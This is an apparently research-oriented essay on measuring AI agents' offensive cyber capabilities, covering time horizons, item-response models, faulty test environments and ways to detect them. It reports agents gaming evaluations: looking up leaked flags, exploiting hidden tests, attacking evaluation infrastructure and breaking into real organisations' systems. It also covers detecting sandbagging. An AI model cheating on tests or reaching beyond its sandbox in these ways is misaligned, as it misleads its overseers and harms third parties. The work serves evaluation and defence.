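Peters made an early attempt in mid-2025, using five benchmarks whose tasks ranged from half-second commands to a challenge with a first-solve time of 25 hours. The best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and horizons were doubling about every five months. The human times were the weakest part of the study, because Peters estimated most of them with the help of an AI model and only Cybench supplied times from real competitors. Each model also attempted each task only once, and all the longer tasks were CTF challenges. Peters later announced an extended study with three to five runs per task, benchmarks based on real vulnerabilities, and a paid security expert to estimate the times.

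Lyptus Research recruited professionals through a call for participants, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, which offered paid work on tasks matched to each person's skills. Ten experts took part in the study, which used 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. With a budget of 2 million tokens, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours. Raising the budget to 10 million tokens increased GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the 5.7-month doubling time that Lyptus found for the period since 2024, the same increase would take ten months of progress.

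*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* presents AISI's results from May 2026. The tasks are self-contained exercises in skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate times for the rest. AISI reports 80% horizons with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, such as 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| | Peters | Lyptus | AISI |
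|---|---|---|---|
| Source of human times | Mostly AI-assisted estimates | Ten professionals | Over a third timed, the rest estimated by experts |
| Success rate | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Agent's limit per task | Up to 25 tool calls | 2 or 10 million tokens | 2.5 million tokens |
| Horizon | 6 minutes (best models of mid-2025) | About 3 hours, or 10.5 with the larger budget | 16 minutes (Sonnet 4.5) |
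| Recent doubling time | About 5 months | 5.7 months | 4.7 months, before the two newest models |

The doubling times agree fairly well, but the horizons do not. A horizon of six minutes in spring or summer 2025, doubling every five months, would reach 15 to 25 minutes by February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out, but Lyptus measured about three hours. Most of that difference probably comes from the methods. Peters allowed few tool calls and based many estimates on first-solve times, which make tasks, and therefore horizons, look shorter.

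In AISI's newest results, the tasks were too easy to measure two agents precisely. Only six of the tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six in every run, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them in every run. An agent that succeeds at every task has no finite horizon, for the same reason that it has no finite ability in a Rasch model. Both models were far enough above the earlier trend that AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun, and the intervals for their horizons have very high upper ends. Without the token limit, AISI could not calculate horizons at all, but the limit also lowers the horizons it publishes.

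METR has had the same problem with software tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the tasks behind its original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for the leading models. Most were CTF challenges or machine-learning tasks, which are the kinds of task developers train their models on. One or two extra successes among the 14 could raise a model's horizon considerably.

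METR published a new version on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, assess public models on capabilities that could speed up AI research, and the full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks make it possible to measure more capable models, but timing people on them is expensive. Another forum post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, predicts that building and timing such tasks will become exponentially harder, and notes that most work that takes a person 16 hours or more isn't self-contained. It suggests calibrated AI judges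 as one alternative to timing people. Calibration would matter because language models can overestimate these times, as two did for Cybench.

### Whose time is it?

Human expert time depends heavily on which expert is timed. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors several real issues from METR's code and compared their times with those of the code's maintainers. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. On one issue, a maintainer needed 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' success rates were roughly what the contractors' times predicted, and lower than the maintainers' times predicted. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a factor of 5 to 18 equals 11 to 20 months of progress.

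For hacking, the contractor is probably the better comparison in most cases, since an outside attacker doesn't know the network either. An administrator of the same network might do in ten minutes what takes an outsider a day. Specialisation also affects completion times. Lyptus matched tasks to people's skills, so its times are likely to be shorter than those of a general security professional who had to learn the technique first.

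Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter. Suppose ten people try a task with a limit of eight hours. Four finish, in 2, 3, 4 and 6 hours, and six don't. The geometric mean of the successful times is 3.5 hours, so this would count as a 3.5-hour task under METR's method, although most of the ten couldn't finish it in eight. In METR's largest set of longer tasks, 286 of about 460 attempts succeeded and met the study's rules, and on the longest tasks the success rate was often below half.

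Kwa and colleagues dropped the failures because many were poor evidence of a task's difficulty. Their payment scheme rewarded contractors for giving up early and moving on, and some contractors lacked the expertise for a particular task. Using the same formula as for the agents, they also calculated a horizon of about 1.5 hours for the contractors, who were paid for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low. Still, it shows that an agent with a two-hour horizon could have beaten the people whose times define the scale, so a reader can't tell from the number of hours alone whether an agent is better or worse than an expert.

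Some expert times are estimates. METR's researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that lacked a successful timed attempt. Nearly two thirds of AISI's tasks have estimated times, and even the six longest have only a few timed attempts.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates how much these problems affect METR's figures. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%. If all the times were wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

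In the formula, multiplying every human time by the same number adds a constant to every ln t, and so to every ln h, which leaves the growth rate unchanged. An error that grows with task length would change the measured growth rate. For example, if the most skilled people did the hardest tasks, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short. Suppose the recorded time is proportional to the true time raised to the power 0.8. Then ln h would grow at 80% of its true rate, and a true doubling time of four months would appear as five. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and asked METR for the data.

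### When agents and people find different tasks hard

Better timing would not remove every problem, because a task can be quick for a person and hard for an agent. Psychometricians use the term differential item functioning when a task is easier for one kind of solver than for another of equal overall ability. Examiners check for this in cases such as a maths question containing a word that pupils from one region don't know.

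The competition study *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* makes such a comparison possible, because twelve agents (four scaffolds, each with three AI models) attempted the same 17 new challenges as the human teams. These are some of the success rates:

| Challenge | Human teams | Agents | Agents' lead in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, cryptography | 63% | 33% | −1.2 |
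| C2, cryptography | 51% | 75% | 1.1 |
| R2, reverse engineering | 35% | 25% | −0.5 |
| W2, web | 5% | 33% | 2.3 |
| O3, logic | 44% | 92% | 2.6 |

On average, the agents solved 33% of the 17 challenges and the human teams solved 25%. If the groups differed only in ability, the agents should usually be ahead on each challenge, but they were well behind on C1. C1 was 0.8 logits easier than O3 for the human teams but 3.1 logits harder for the agents.

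The size of this reversal is uncertain. A simple 95% interval for the total swing of 3.8 logits runs from 1.3 to 6.4, which is too narrow because C1 and O3 are among the most extreme cases and the twelve agents share three AI models. The study's gaps for whole categories also need careful interpretation because they are sums over the challenges in each category. In reverse engineering, agents trailed by 10.5 points in total, but by an average of 3.5 points per challenge.

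Human teams could skip challenges while all the agents tried every one, so some of the agents' lead on O3 may not reflect difficulty. Skipping can't explain the C1 results, because it would have lowered the human rate and humans still did better. The test setup also affected the results. In one reverse-engineering challenge, the solver had to open a graphical program, but an agent had no display and used up its budget trying to run it.

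In a model, the analyst can add a term, d, for how much harder a target is for agents than for people:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b − dG

where G is 1 for an agent and 0 for a person. Raising every d by one logit and every agent's ability by one logit changes no prediction. The results can therefore show that C1 is harder for agents relative to O3, but not whether hacking tasks in general suit agents or agents are simply more able. BRIDGE contains a similar measure, because a task that lies above or below its line takes people more or less time than the agents' results would suggest.

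Claims that an agent has reached "expert level" usually rest on an average over tasks rated by human expert time. An agent that always solves half of a set of three-hour tasks and never solves the other half has a 50% success rate at three hours, the same as an agent with an even chance on each task. With repeated runs, the second agent will eventually solve every task, while the first will still fail on half of them. On a network where every step is necessary, a single step of a kind the first agent can't do will stop it, however quickly an expert would complete that step.

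The comparison group can also inflate the claim. The best agent in the competition scored enough points for second place among the human teams. But 34 of the 41 people in the accompanying study were undergraduates, and the participants had an AI assistant. The result shows that the agent could outperform most teams of students with AI help on these challenges, but not how it compares with someone who breaks into networks for a living.

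## How a faulty environment changes the estimates

An environment fault changes how often solvers reach the goal. The change may be attributed to the agent's ability, to the target's difficulty or partly to each, depending on what the fault does and which of the two the evaluator estimates.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sorts faults by where they occur. Task validity fails if an agent can complete the task without the skill it is supposed to test, or if a skilled agent can't complete it. Outcome validity fails if the scoring is wrong about whether the agent completed the task. For a statistical model, it is more useful to sort faults by what they do to the success curve:

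| Fault | Effect on the success curve |
|---|---|
| Target easier for every solver | The difficulty falls by the same amount for everyone |
| Fault present for some agents or dates only | One target has two difficulties |
| Extra route that only some solvers find | Those solvers have a second chance of success |
| Answer within reach | The lower limit rises, whatever the difficulty |
| Goal unreachable | The upper limit falls, to zero if no run can succeed |

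One mistake can have several of these effects. For example, an open internet connection may let the agent look up a published solution for one target but make no difference on another.

### A target that is easier than its rating

In CVE-Bench, agents have to exploit known vulnerabilities in web applications. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang list faults they found in their first version. One task let anyone open the administrator's page without a password, and two others counted a failed login as a success. Nine tasks gave credit for traces of a certain attack in a log, even if the attack had never taken effect. After Zhu and colleagues changed those nine tasks to require agents to extract specific data, success rates fell by up to 32.5%.

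Faults like these distort the ability estimate most when the evaluator has fixed the difficulty in advance, for example from a judge's rating or from human times. Suppose the evaluator rates a range at b = 3, but a fault makes its real difficulty 0. An agent solves it in 9 of 10 runs, which gives log-odds of 2.2. The evaluator adds this to the rating and reports an ability of 5.2, which is too high by the full 3 logits, because the agent's real ability is 2.2. On a range that really had a difficulty of 3, the evaluator would expect the agent to succeed in 90% of runs, but the true rate would be 31%. In METR's formula, with a slope of 1, an error of 3 logits makes the time horizon 20 times too long.

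An evaluator who treats the difficulty rating as uncertain makes a smaller error. Suppose other targets put the agent's ability at 2.2 with a standard error of 0.5, and the target's difficulty rating of 3 has a standard deviation of 1. Over many runs, the agent succeeds 90% of the time, which is 3 logits better than expected. A Bayesian fit divides this surplus in proportion to the two variances, 0.25 and 1, so the ability estimate rises by 0.6 to 2.8 and the difficulty estimate falls by 2.4 to 0.6. Fixing the difficulty is the same as giving the rating a standard deviation of zero, which adds the whole surplus to the ability estimate.

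### A fault that every agent meets

When the fit estimates difficulty from the agents' results, a shared fault has a different effect. In the earlier table of two agents and two targets, agent A solved target X in 80% of runs and target Y in 50%, and agent B solved them in 50% and 20%. Now suppose a fault makes Y 2 logits easier for both agents:

| | Target X | Target Y with the fault | Average | Average without the fault |
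|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 88% | 84% | 65% |
| Agent B | 50% | 65% | 57% | 35% |

Both averages rise by about 20 points, but A is still 1.39 logits ahead on each target, so the estimated gap between the agents doesn't change. The estimated difficulty of Y falls from 1.39 to −0.61, which is correct for Y as it was when the agents attacked it.

The estimated gap between A and B would also be unchanged if B had never attempted Y. Both agents would still have attempted X, so they could be compared on it, and the fault would affect only the estimated difficulty of Y. If A had attempted only Y and B only X, their results would provide no basis for comparison. An evaluator who then relied on the original ratings of X and Y would estimate that A was 3.39 logits ahead of B.

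Joint estimation therefore keeps comparisons between agents accurate if the fault adds the same number of logits for every agent that attempts the target, and if other targets link the agents. Claims about the system that the target was meant to represent can still be wrong. A's 88% on Y shows that A can usually defeat Y as built, but A would succeed in only half of its runs against Y as designed, and the fit would not show this. A fault that made every target 2 logits easier would be even harder to notice, because all the gaps between agents and between targets would still be correct. Every agent would then look better than it is against real networks.

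### A fault that only some agents meet

Suppose instead that only A meets the fault on Y. A's success rates are now 80% and 88%, while B's are still 50% and 20%. A leads by 1.39 logits on X and 3.39 on Y, so no single gap fits both. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap is 2.33 logits, which implies that A's odds of success are ten times B's on any target. Without the fault, they would be four times B's.

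Adding targets without faults reduces the error. If A and B attempt ten equally hard targets and A encounters the same fault on one of them, the estimated gap is 1.52 logits, but evaluators rarely have that many cyber ranges.

Agents in the same study can face different versions of a target. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 comparison of two ranges, with 122 runs by seven models. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it had to exceed the task's intended scope to reach the goal. If these runs are spread unevenly across models, the models with more of them will seem less able, or more inclined to break rules, than they would under the correct prompt.

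Faults can also develop after a benchmark's release. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) attributes seven recorded failures, 4.7% of the total, to broken tasks. Some tasks on the open web sent agents to search engines that no longer existed or to pages that blocked automated visitors. Agents tested while the sites still worked had an easier test than those tested later, so comparing scores across dates would understate progress.

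Repairing an environment creates the same problem if results from before and after the repair go into the matrix as one target. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI had tightened its controls on internet access by October 2026. An agent that could download tools freely in July and one that can't in October face different targets, even if the simulated network is identical.

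### An extra route to the goal

Some faults open a second path to success without making the intended one easier. In CVE-Bench, an agent built on GPT-4o consistently solved a fairly complex task that seemed too hard for it. The task was to make a web application contact a certain server, but the agent had contacted the server directly. Zhu and colleagues closed this path in the three tasks it affected, and success rates fell by up to 10%.

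CAISI found similar loopholes in its own version of the benchmark. The scoring checked whether the target server had reached a particular state, which several models achieved without exploiting the intended vulnerability, for instance by overloading the server until it stopped responding. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that at least 4.8% of CAISI's runs on this version succeeded through such a loophole.

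If either path is enough, a run fails only when the agent finds neither. With P₁ for the chance of finding the intended path and P₂ for the chance of finding the unintended one,

P = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)

This assumes that finding one path is independent of finding the other, given the agent's ability. The assumption won't hold exactly if searching for loopholes leaves the agent fewer tokens for the intended attack.

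The shape of the curve depends on which agents find the unintended path. If every agent finds it in 30% of runs, P₂ is 0.3 and the formula becomes the three-parameter model with a lower limit of 0.3. On a target with an intended difficulty of 3, agents with abilities of 0 and 1 should succeed in 5% and 12% of runs, a gap of 1 logit. With the unintended path, they succeed in 33% and 38%, and the gap shrinks to 0.22. For agents with abilities of 5 and 6, the gap is still 0.97. So even a fault that all agents encounter can distort comparisons, because it adds more logits for weaker agents than for stronger ones.

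If the unintended path also takes skill, it has a difficulty of its own, u, and the odds of success are

(1 + e^(θ − b))(1 + e^(θ − u)) − 1

This formula mirrors the one for a range where every step is necessary. When both paths have a difficulty of 3, an agent with an ability of 2.1 has an even chance of success. Each extra logit of ability adds about one logit to the log-odds of success for weak agents, but almost two for strong ones. A two-parameter fit would give the target a higher discrimination than either path has, so a target with an unintended way in could be mistaken for one that distinguishes unusually well between agents of different ability.

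The evidence on which curve is more realistic is mixed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined sometimes tried prohibited or out-of-scope actions in cyber tests, but the rate showed no clear trend with capability. NIST's *Background* cites a study by Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic researchers in which more capable models generally cheated more often on impossible versions of common benchmarks, where an honest agent always fails. Neither result shows how P₂ varies with ability, since a stronger agent may try loopholes no more often than a weak one but succeed with them more often.

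Two equally able agents can also differ in whether they look for a loophole. Suppose agents C and D both have an ability of 0 and attempt a target of difficulty 3. C finds the loophole in 60% of its runs and D never looks for one. C then succeeds in 62% of runs and D in 5%, a gap of 3.5 logits despite their equal hacking ability. NIST likewise warns that loopholes penalise models that keep to the intent of the instructions. In its view, the validity of the measurement depends on the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model knew that it was breaking a rule.

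A target can be faulty even if no agent exploited it in past runs. In an audit of AutoLab's tasks, *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) found that the presence of a shortcut and agents' use of it varied independently. Several agents solved tasks in the intended way even though shortcuts were available. The next agent may take the shortcut, and its ability estimate will then jump for a reason unrelated to skill.

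### Answers within reach

An agent that can access the flag directly can succeed without hacking the target. CAISI discovered that a configuration file in its copy of Cybench contained the flag for one challenge and that agents had found it. It also found that agents had retrieved flags from walkthroughs on the internet, once for o3 and three times for GPT-5. Models also searched for published solutions several times in Peters's 2025 study of time horizons for hacking, until Peters restricted their network access.

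A leaked answer distorts results most on the hardest targets, which are also the ones that matter most to a claim that an agent has crossed a threshold. Suppose an agent with an ability of 0 finds the leaked answer in 60% of its runs. On a target of difficulty 0, its success rate rises from 50% to 80%, a gain of 1.4 logits. On a target of difficulty 5, the rate rises from under 1% to 60%, a gain of 5.4 logits.

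Estimates of how often agents cheat differ greatly. Hamin and Edelman report that agents succeeded by looking up the answer in 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench runs. In *Every Model Cheats*, a study for the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) audited runs by 22 newer models on 23 offensive tasks and found that 37.1% of the successes involved cheating. Agents searched for solutions, read flag files in the evaluation's infrastructure or probed the software containers around the task. CAISI's figure is a share of all runs, including failures, rather than of successes only. CAISI also calls it a lower bound, and most of the models it examined never looked up an answer successfully. These differences probably explain part of the gap, but newer models may also cheat more.

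In Kouremetis's data, the average pass rate was 41.5%, and it fell to 26.1% without the cheated successes, a difference of about 0.7 logits on average. Some models' pass rates were up to five times their rates without the cheated successes, so the ranking of agents could change as well. But 26.1% is probably too low as a measure of ability, since an agent that looked up an answer might have solved the task without it. The cheating rate also depended on the prompt. The strictest instructions reduced it from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more under an anti-cheating prompt.

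METR (2026) shows how much can depend on the treatment of such runs. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in METR's software tasks, or used forbidden strategies, more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. Its 50% time horizon came out three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
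| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The first treatment assumes that the agent would have failed all of those runs without the fault, and the last assumes that it would have succeeded in all of them. Discarding the runs assumes that they were typical, and it left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. With the slopes of roughly 0.8 to 1 implied by METR's earlier data, that is a difference of 2.5 to 3.2 logits, as large as the error in the invented example of a range with the wrong rating. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

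Unintended internet access, which can expose published solutions, affected tests of at least two developers' models in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes CTF challenges in an environment run by Irregular. The prompt stated that the agents had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had also reached the internet from tests at Irregular, and that one had attacked a real website that happened to share the fictional target's name.

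These six runs are too few to move an ability estimate much, and they probably lowered it, because an agent that attacks a real company's server is using its budget on a machine that doesn't hold the simulated challenge's flag. However, the count is a poor measure of the fault's total effect because it covers only intrusions into real organisations. An agent that used the connection to read a walkthrough or download a tool would have harmed nobody, so it wouldn't be counted, but it could have gained a success. Since the fault was present for models from both developers, a comparison between them may be more trustworthy than either one's absolute result, if the models used the connection in similar ways.

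### Goals that no agent can reach

Peters found that some tasks in existing benchmarks were unsolvable. In ExploitGym, agents must turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits that take full control of a program. Many of these tasks are unsolvable because some real vulnerabilities can only crash a program. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* quotes an estimate from the benchmark's creators that 60% to 70% of the tasks are solvable in the standard configuration. If the true share is 65%, an agent that scores 50% has solved about 77% of the solvable tasks.

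Faulty scoring can have the same effect as a blocked path. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an audit of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, in which the scoring for one group of browser tasks relied on page elements it could no longer find, leading to a 28% underestimate of performance.

In a joint fit, a target that is always impossible does not affect the estimated gaps between agents, because no agent solves it. With fixed difficulties, failures on that target lower the ability estimate. Suppose an agent has an ability of 2.2 and a judge rated two targets at 0. The agent solves the first in 90% of runs and never solves the second, which is impossible. Its average solve rate of 45% gives an ability estimate of −0.2, which is 2.4 logits too low.

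Intermittent faults are worse for a joint fit, because the target still produces some successes and stays in the comparison. If one run in five fails whatever the agent does, two agents that would otherwise solve the target in 90% and 98% of runs solve it in 72% and 78%. The gap between them shrinks from 1.7 logits to 0.3.

An unreachable goal can also lead agents to exploit other faults. AISI accidentally misconfigured one cyber task so that no agent could solve it, and the model under test responded by trying to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure through an external service. In five of the six runs that Anthropic identified, Claude turned to real systems after it had trouble reaching the simulated target. AISI also thinks that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but it saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve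 the task as intended. If such an attempt reaches the flag, the matrix records a success on a target that could not be solved as intended, and a fit with a fixed difficulty counts the agent as having defeated it.

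## Finding faults and correcting for them

Many faults show up in the response matrix as results that don't fit the pattern of the rest. An evaluator who has already fitted a Rasch model can look for these results without any new runs.

### Residuals

The simplest check compares each cell of the matrix with the model's prediction. If a solver succeeded in k of n runs and the predicted chance of success is P, the standardised residual is

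z = (k − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

The numerator is observed successes minus expected successes, and the denominator is how much that difference typically varies by chance. An agent with an ability of 0 has a 12% chance of success against a target of difficulty 2, so ten runs should give 1.2 successes on average, with a standard deviation of 1.02. If the agent succeeds six times, z is 4.7.

Analysts often look more closely at residuals above about 2 or below about -2, but z can exaggerate how unlikely a result is when there are few runs. On a normal curve, the chance of a value of 4.7 or more is about one in 700,000, whereas the exact binomial chance of six or more successes here is one in 2,500. A matrix with 8 agents and 40 targets has 320 cells, so a result that rare would appear in at least one cell by luck about one time in eight.

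Small matrices also hide faults because the fit adjusts to them. In the earlier example, agent A met a fault that made target Y 2 logits easier, and agent B did not. These are the success rates, with the fitted model's predictions in brackets:

| | Target X | Target Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% (88%) | 88% (80%) |
| Agent B | 50% (42%) | 20% (28%) |

Every prediction is wrong by eight points. With ten runs per cell, no residual exceeds 0.8 in size, which is too small to reveal the fault. With 100 runs per cell, the residuals range from 1.6 to 2.5 in size. These clearly show that something is wrong, but the largest is for agent A on target X, which has no fault.

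The remedy is to estimate abilities from the other targets, then compare the suspect target's results with those estimates. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) does this for multiple-choice questions, estimating abilities from questions whose results agree with the rest of the benchmark, then fitting the remaining questions one at a time with those abilities fixed. In GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions, it flagged 6 of 165 as probably having the wrong answer marked as correct. A cyber evaluator needs enough other targets for this to work, and with only X and Y, excluding the suspect target leaves just one.

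### Fit statistics for targets

Two statistics summarise a target's residuals, and both should be close to 1. Outfit is the average of z² over all solvers. Infit divides the sum of the squared surpluses by the sum of their expected variances, which gives less weight to solvers for whom the target was far too easy or too hard.

Suppose four agents with abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 attempt a target of difficulty 2 ten times each, and succeed 6, 3, 5 and 7 times. The last three results are almost exactly as predicted. The first result has a z² of 22, so the target's outfit is 5.5 and its infit is 3.1. A large outfit with a smaller infit is typical when a few solvers get very unlikely results, such as when a weak agent finds a leaked flag.

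Values well below 1 mean that the results are more predictable than they should be. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) notes that this can indicate that questions depend on each other. Hacking targets depend on each other when they share code or credentials.

There is no agreed limit for an acceptable outfit value. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) uses 1.30, and 1.1 for samples of more than 1,000 people. Neither limit suits a typical cyber matrix, because with eight agents and many runs each, a target with no faults has about a 24% chance of an outfit above 1.30. An evaluator can find a better limit by simulating fault-free results from the fitted model and checking how high outfit goes.

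The direction of the residuals can help to identify the fault, although each pattern also has an innocent explanation:

| Pattern | Possible fault | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Weak agents succeed too often | The answer is within reach | They are good at the one skill the target needs |
| Strong agents fail too often | Intermittent crashes, or scoring that rejects valid solutions | A safety filter stopped them |
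| Agents in one scaffold, or on one date, do better than predicted | They faced a different version of the target | The scaffold suits this kind of task |
| Every agent beats the designers' expectations, with no misfit | The target is easier for everyone | The designers' rating was wrong |

The last pattern shows up only when the fit is compared with an outside rating. For example, if the fit estimates a target at 0 with a standard error of 0.5, and a judge rated it at 3 with a standard deviation of 1, the two differ by 2.7 standard deviations.

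Other warning signs can be found without a full model. *Position* recommends examining any item on which success is weakly or negatively correlated with success on the rest of the benchmark. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* counts how often a stronger AI model does worse than a weaker one on the same item, and treats a rate above 30% as a problem for the whole matrix.

However, a clear relation between ability and success doesn't prove that a target is sound. In several multiple-choice benchmarks, *BenchMarker* (2026) found that discrimination tended to be lower for leaked questions and higher for questions with shortcuts. The result for shortcuts agrees with the earlier calculation for an unintended route that takes skill.

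Automatic rejection rules from school testing would also be dangerous in cyber evaluations. *Automated item evaluation* (2026) describes a test maker that discards, without manual review, any question that fewer than 3% of test takers answer correctly. That rule would discard the ranges that only the newest agent can beat, which matter most for a capability threshold. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead uses response patterns to choose which questions experts should review. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) likewise uses statistical flags to guide review and doesn't treat them as proof of a defect.

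### Agents with improbable results

The same arithmetic can test an agent when applied along a row of the matrix. Suppose an agent with an ability of 0 makes one run at a target of difficulty −2 and one at a target of difficulty 2. It has a 78% chance of solving only the easy target and a 1.4% chance of solving only the hard one. Both results give the same estimated ability, because each is one success in two runs, but the second is unlikely enough to be a reason to read the transcripts.

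Psychometricians call such checks person-fit statistics. A common one, l_z, takes the log-likelihood of a solver's results at its estimated ability, subtracts the value expected at that ability, and divides by the standard deviation. A strongly negative value means the pattern of successes and failures is improbable.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested how well l_z catches AI models that change their behaviour during a test. They fitted two-parameter models to the answers of 192 AI models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions. These benchmarks measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones and tells the truth, so "ability" there means safe behaviour. For the detection test, they used 196 harmful requests. They instructed models to be as cautious as possible because they were being evaluated, and applied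 the instruction in three ways:

| Where the model changed its behaviour | Runs that l_z flagged |
|---|---|
| Only in its weakest category of harm | 90% |
| Only when a trigger phrase appeared | 97% |
| On every question | 35% |

The threshold was set so that l_z would also flag 10% of unaltered models. The paper calls the altered behaviour sandbagging. That term usually means deliberate underperformance, but these models exaggerated their caution and so scored higher on refusals.

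Uniform changes are harder to detect because a model that is more cautious everywhere looks like an ordinary model with a different ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for these changes by estimating the model's ability on a 40-question test and comparing the result with an earlier estimate. This check flagged 84% of the uniform runs, and the two checks together flagged 94% to 97% of each kind of run. They tested only prompted models, and warn that a model trained to evade detection might be harder to catch.

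A 10% false-alarm rate is tolerable only if a flag leads to further checks. If 50 of 1,000 runs were altered and the test caught 45 of them, it would also flag 95 of the 950 genuine runs, so about two thirds of the flagged runs would be genuine.

The contrast between uneven and uniform changes probably carries over to hacking agents. An agent that holds back only on exploit writing, or finds leaked flags for only some hard targets, should produce an improbable pattern of results, but one that underperforms everywhere, or benefits equally from a fault in every target, should not. The detection rates don't carry over. Cyber evaluations rarely have 196 targets or 171 AI models from which to set a threshold, and an agent that is unusually good at cryptography can also produce misfit without any fault or deception.

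### Differences between groups and dates

If a fault affects only some solvers, a test for differential item functioning can be more sensitive than an overall fit statistic. The evaluator divides the solvers into two groups, for instance by scaffold or internet access, and uses the other targets to place both groups on one scale. The evaluator then estimates the suspect target's difficulty separately in each group.

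Suppose the target's difficulty is 1.0 for agents with internet access, with a standard error of 0.4, and 2.5 for agents without it, with a standard error of 0.5. The difference of 1.5 has a standard error of √(0.4² + 0.5²) = 0.64, so it is 2.3 standard errors from zero. That would be notable if the evaluator already suspected this target, but in a check of 40 sound targets, about two would show a difference of at least two standard errors by chance.

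Detecting small differences takes many runs. The Educational Testing Service sorts these differences into three levels, and the highest, C, begins at about 0.64 logits. The test maker in *Automated item evaluation* always reviews questions at level C. Even if every agent had a 50% chance of hacking the target, each group would need about 75 runs before a difference of 0.64 logits would be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

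As in the comparison of agents with people, the test can find only differences relative to the other targets. If internet access helps on half of them, the ability estimates used to match agents are wrong too. Analysts therefore often remove the flagged targets, re-estimate the abilities and repeat the test.

Drift is the same problem, with runs grouped by date. *Position* notes that test makers routinely monitor item statistics because changes in them can reveal a leak. The clearest way to check a hacking target for drift is to rerun an unchanged agent on it later. If the agent solves the target in 3 of 20 runs in March and 12 of 20 in September, the target has become about 2.1 logits easier, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 3.7.

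If the results of a fixed agent without internet access change, the cause must be in the environment or the test setup, because the agent can't have learned a solution published in June. If its results stay the same while newer agents suddenly find this target easier than comparable targets, it is more likely that the solution leaked into their training data.

The comparison fails if the provider has quietly changed the AI model behind the same name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested a check for this that compares a model's answers to 500 questions with its earlier answers. Across 16 services, the check correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models.

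### Why one spectacular success settles nothing

None of these checks works when one agent is far ahead of the others and solves a single new target. Suppose three older agents have abilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, and each fails the new target ten times out of ten. A new agent succeeds in nine of ten runs. It also solves all the older targets every time, so they set only a lower limit on its ability. Two explanations are possible:

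| | Target as designed | Fault | Target as built | New agent's ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound target | 8 | None | 8 | 10.2 |
| Faulty target | 8 | 2 logits easier | 6 | 8.2 |

Both cases predict a 90% success rate for the new agent, with a residual of zero. The three older agents would all fail every run with a probability of 98% in the first case and 88% in the second, and these figures are far too close to tell the cases apart. More runs by the new agent would not help either, so the evaluator needs evidence from outside the matrix.

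### Reading transcripts

A transcript records the agent's commands, the system's responses and often the agent's written reasoning. It can show how the agent reached the goal, and an evaluator can ask whether each step would have worked on the system as designed. For example, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A table of successes and failures would not distinguish these runs from legitimate ones.

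*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger attempt to learn from transcripts. National AI institutes tested two openly available AI models, labelled E and F, on Cybench and on the 79 hacking tasks in another benchmark, Intercode. They ran each task ten times, varied the settings, and searched the Intercode transcripts for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and "Timeout".

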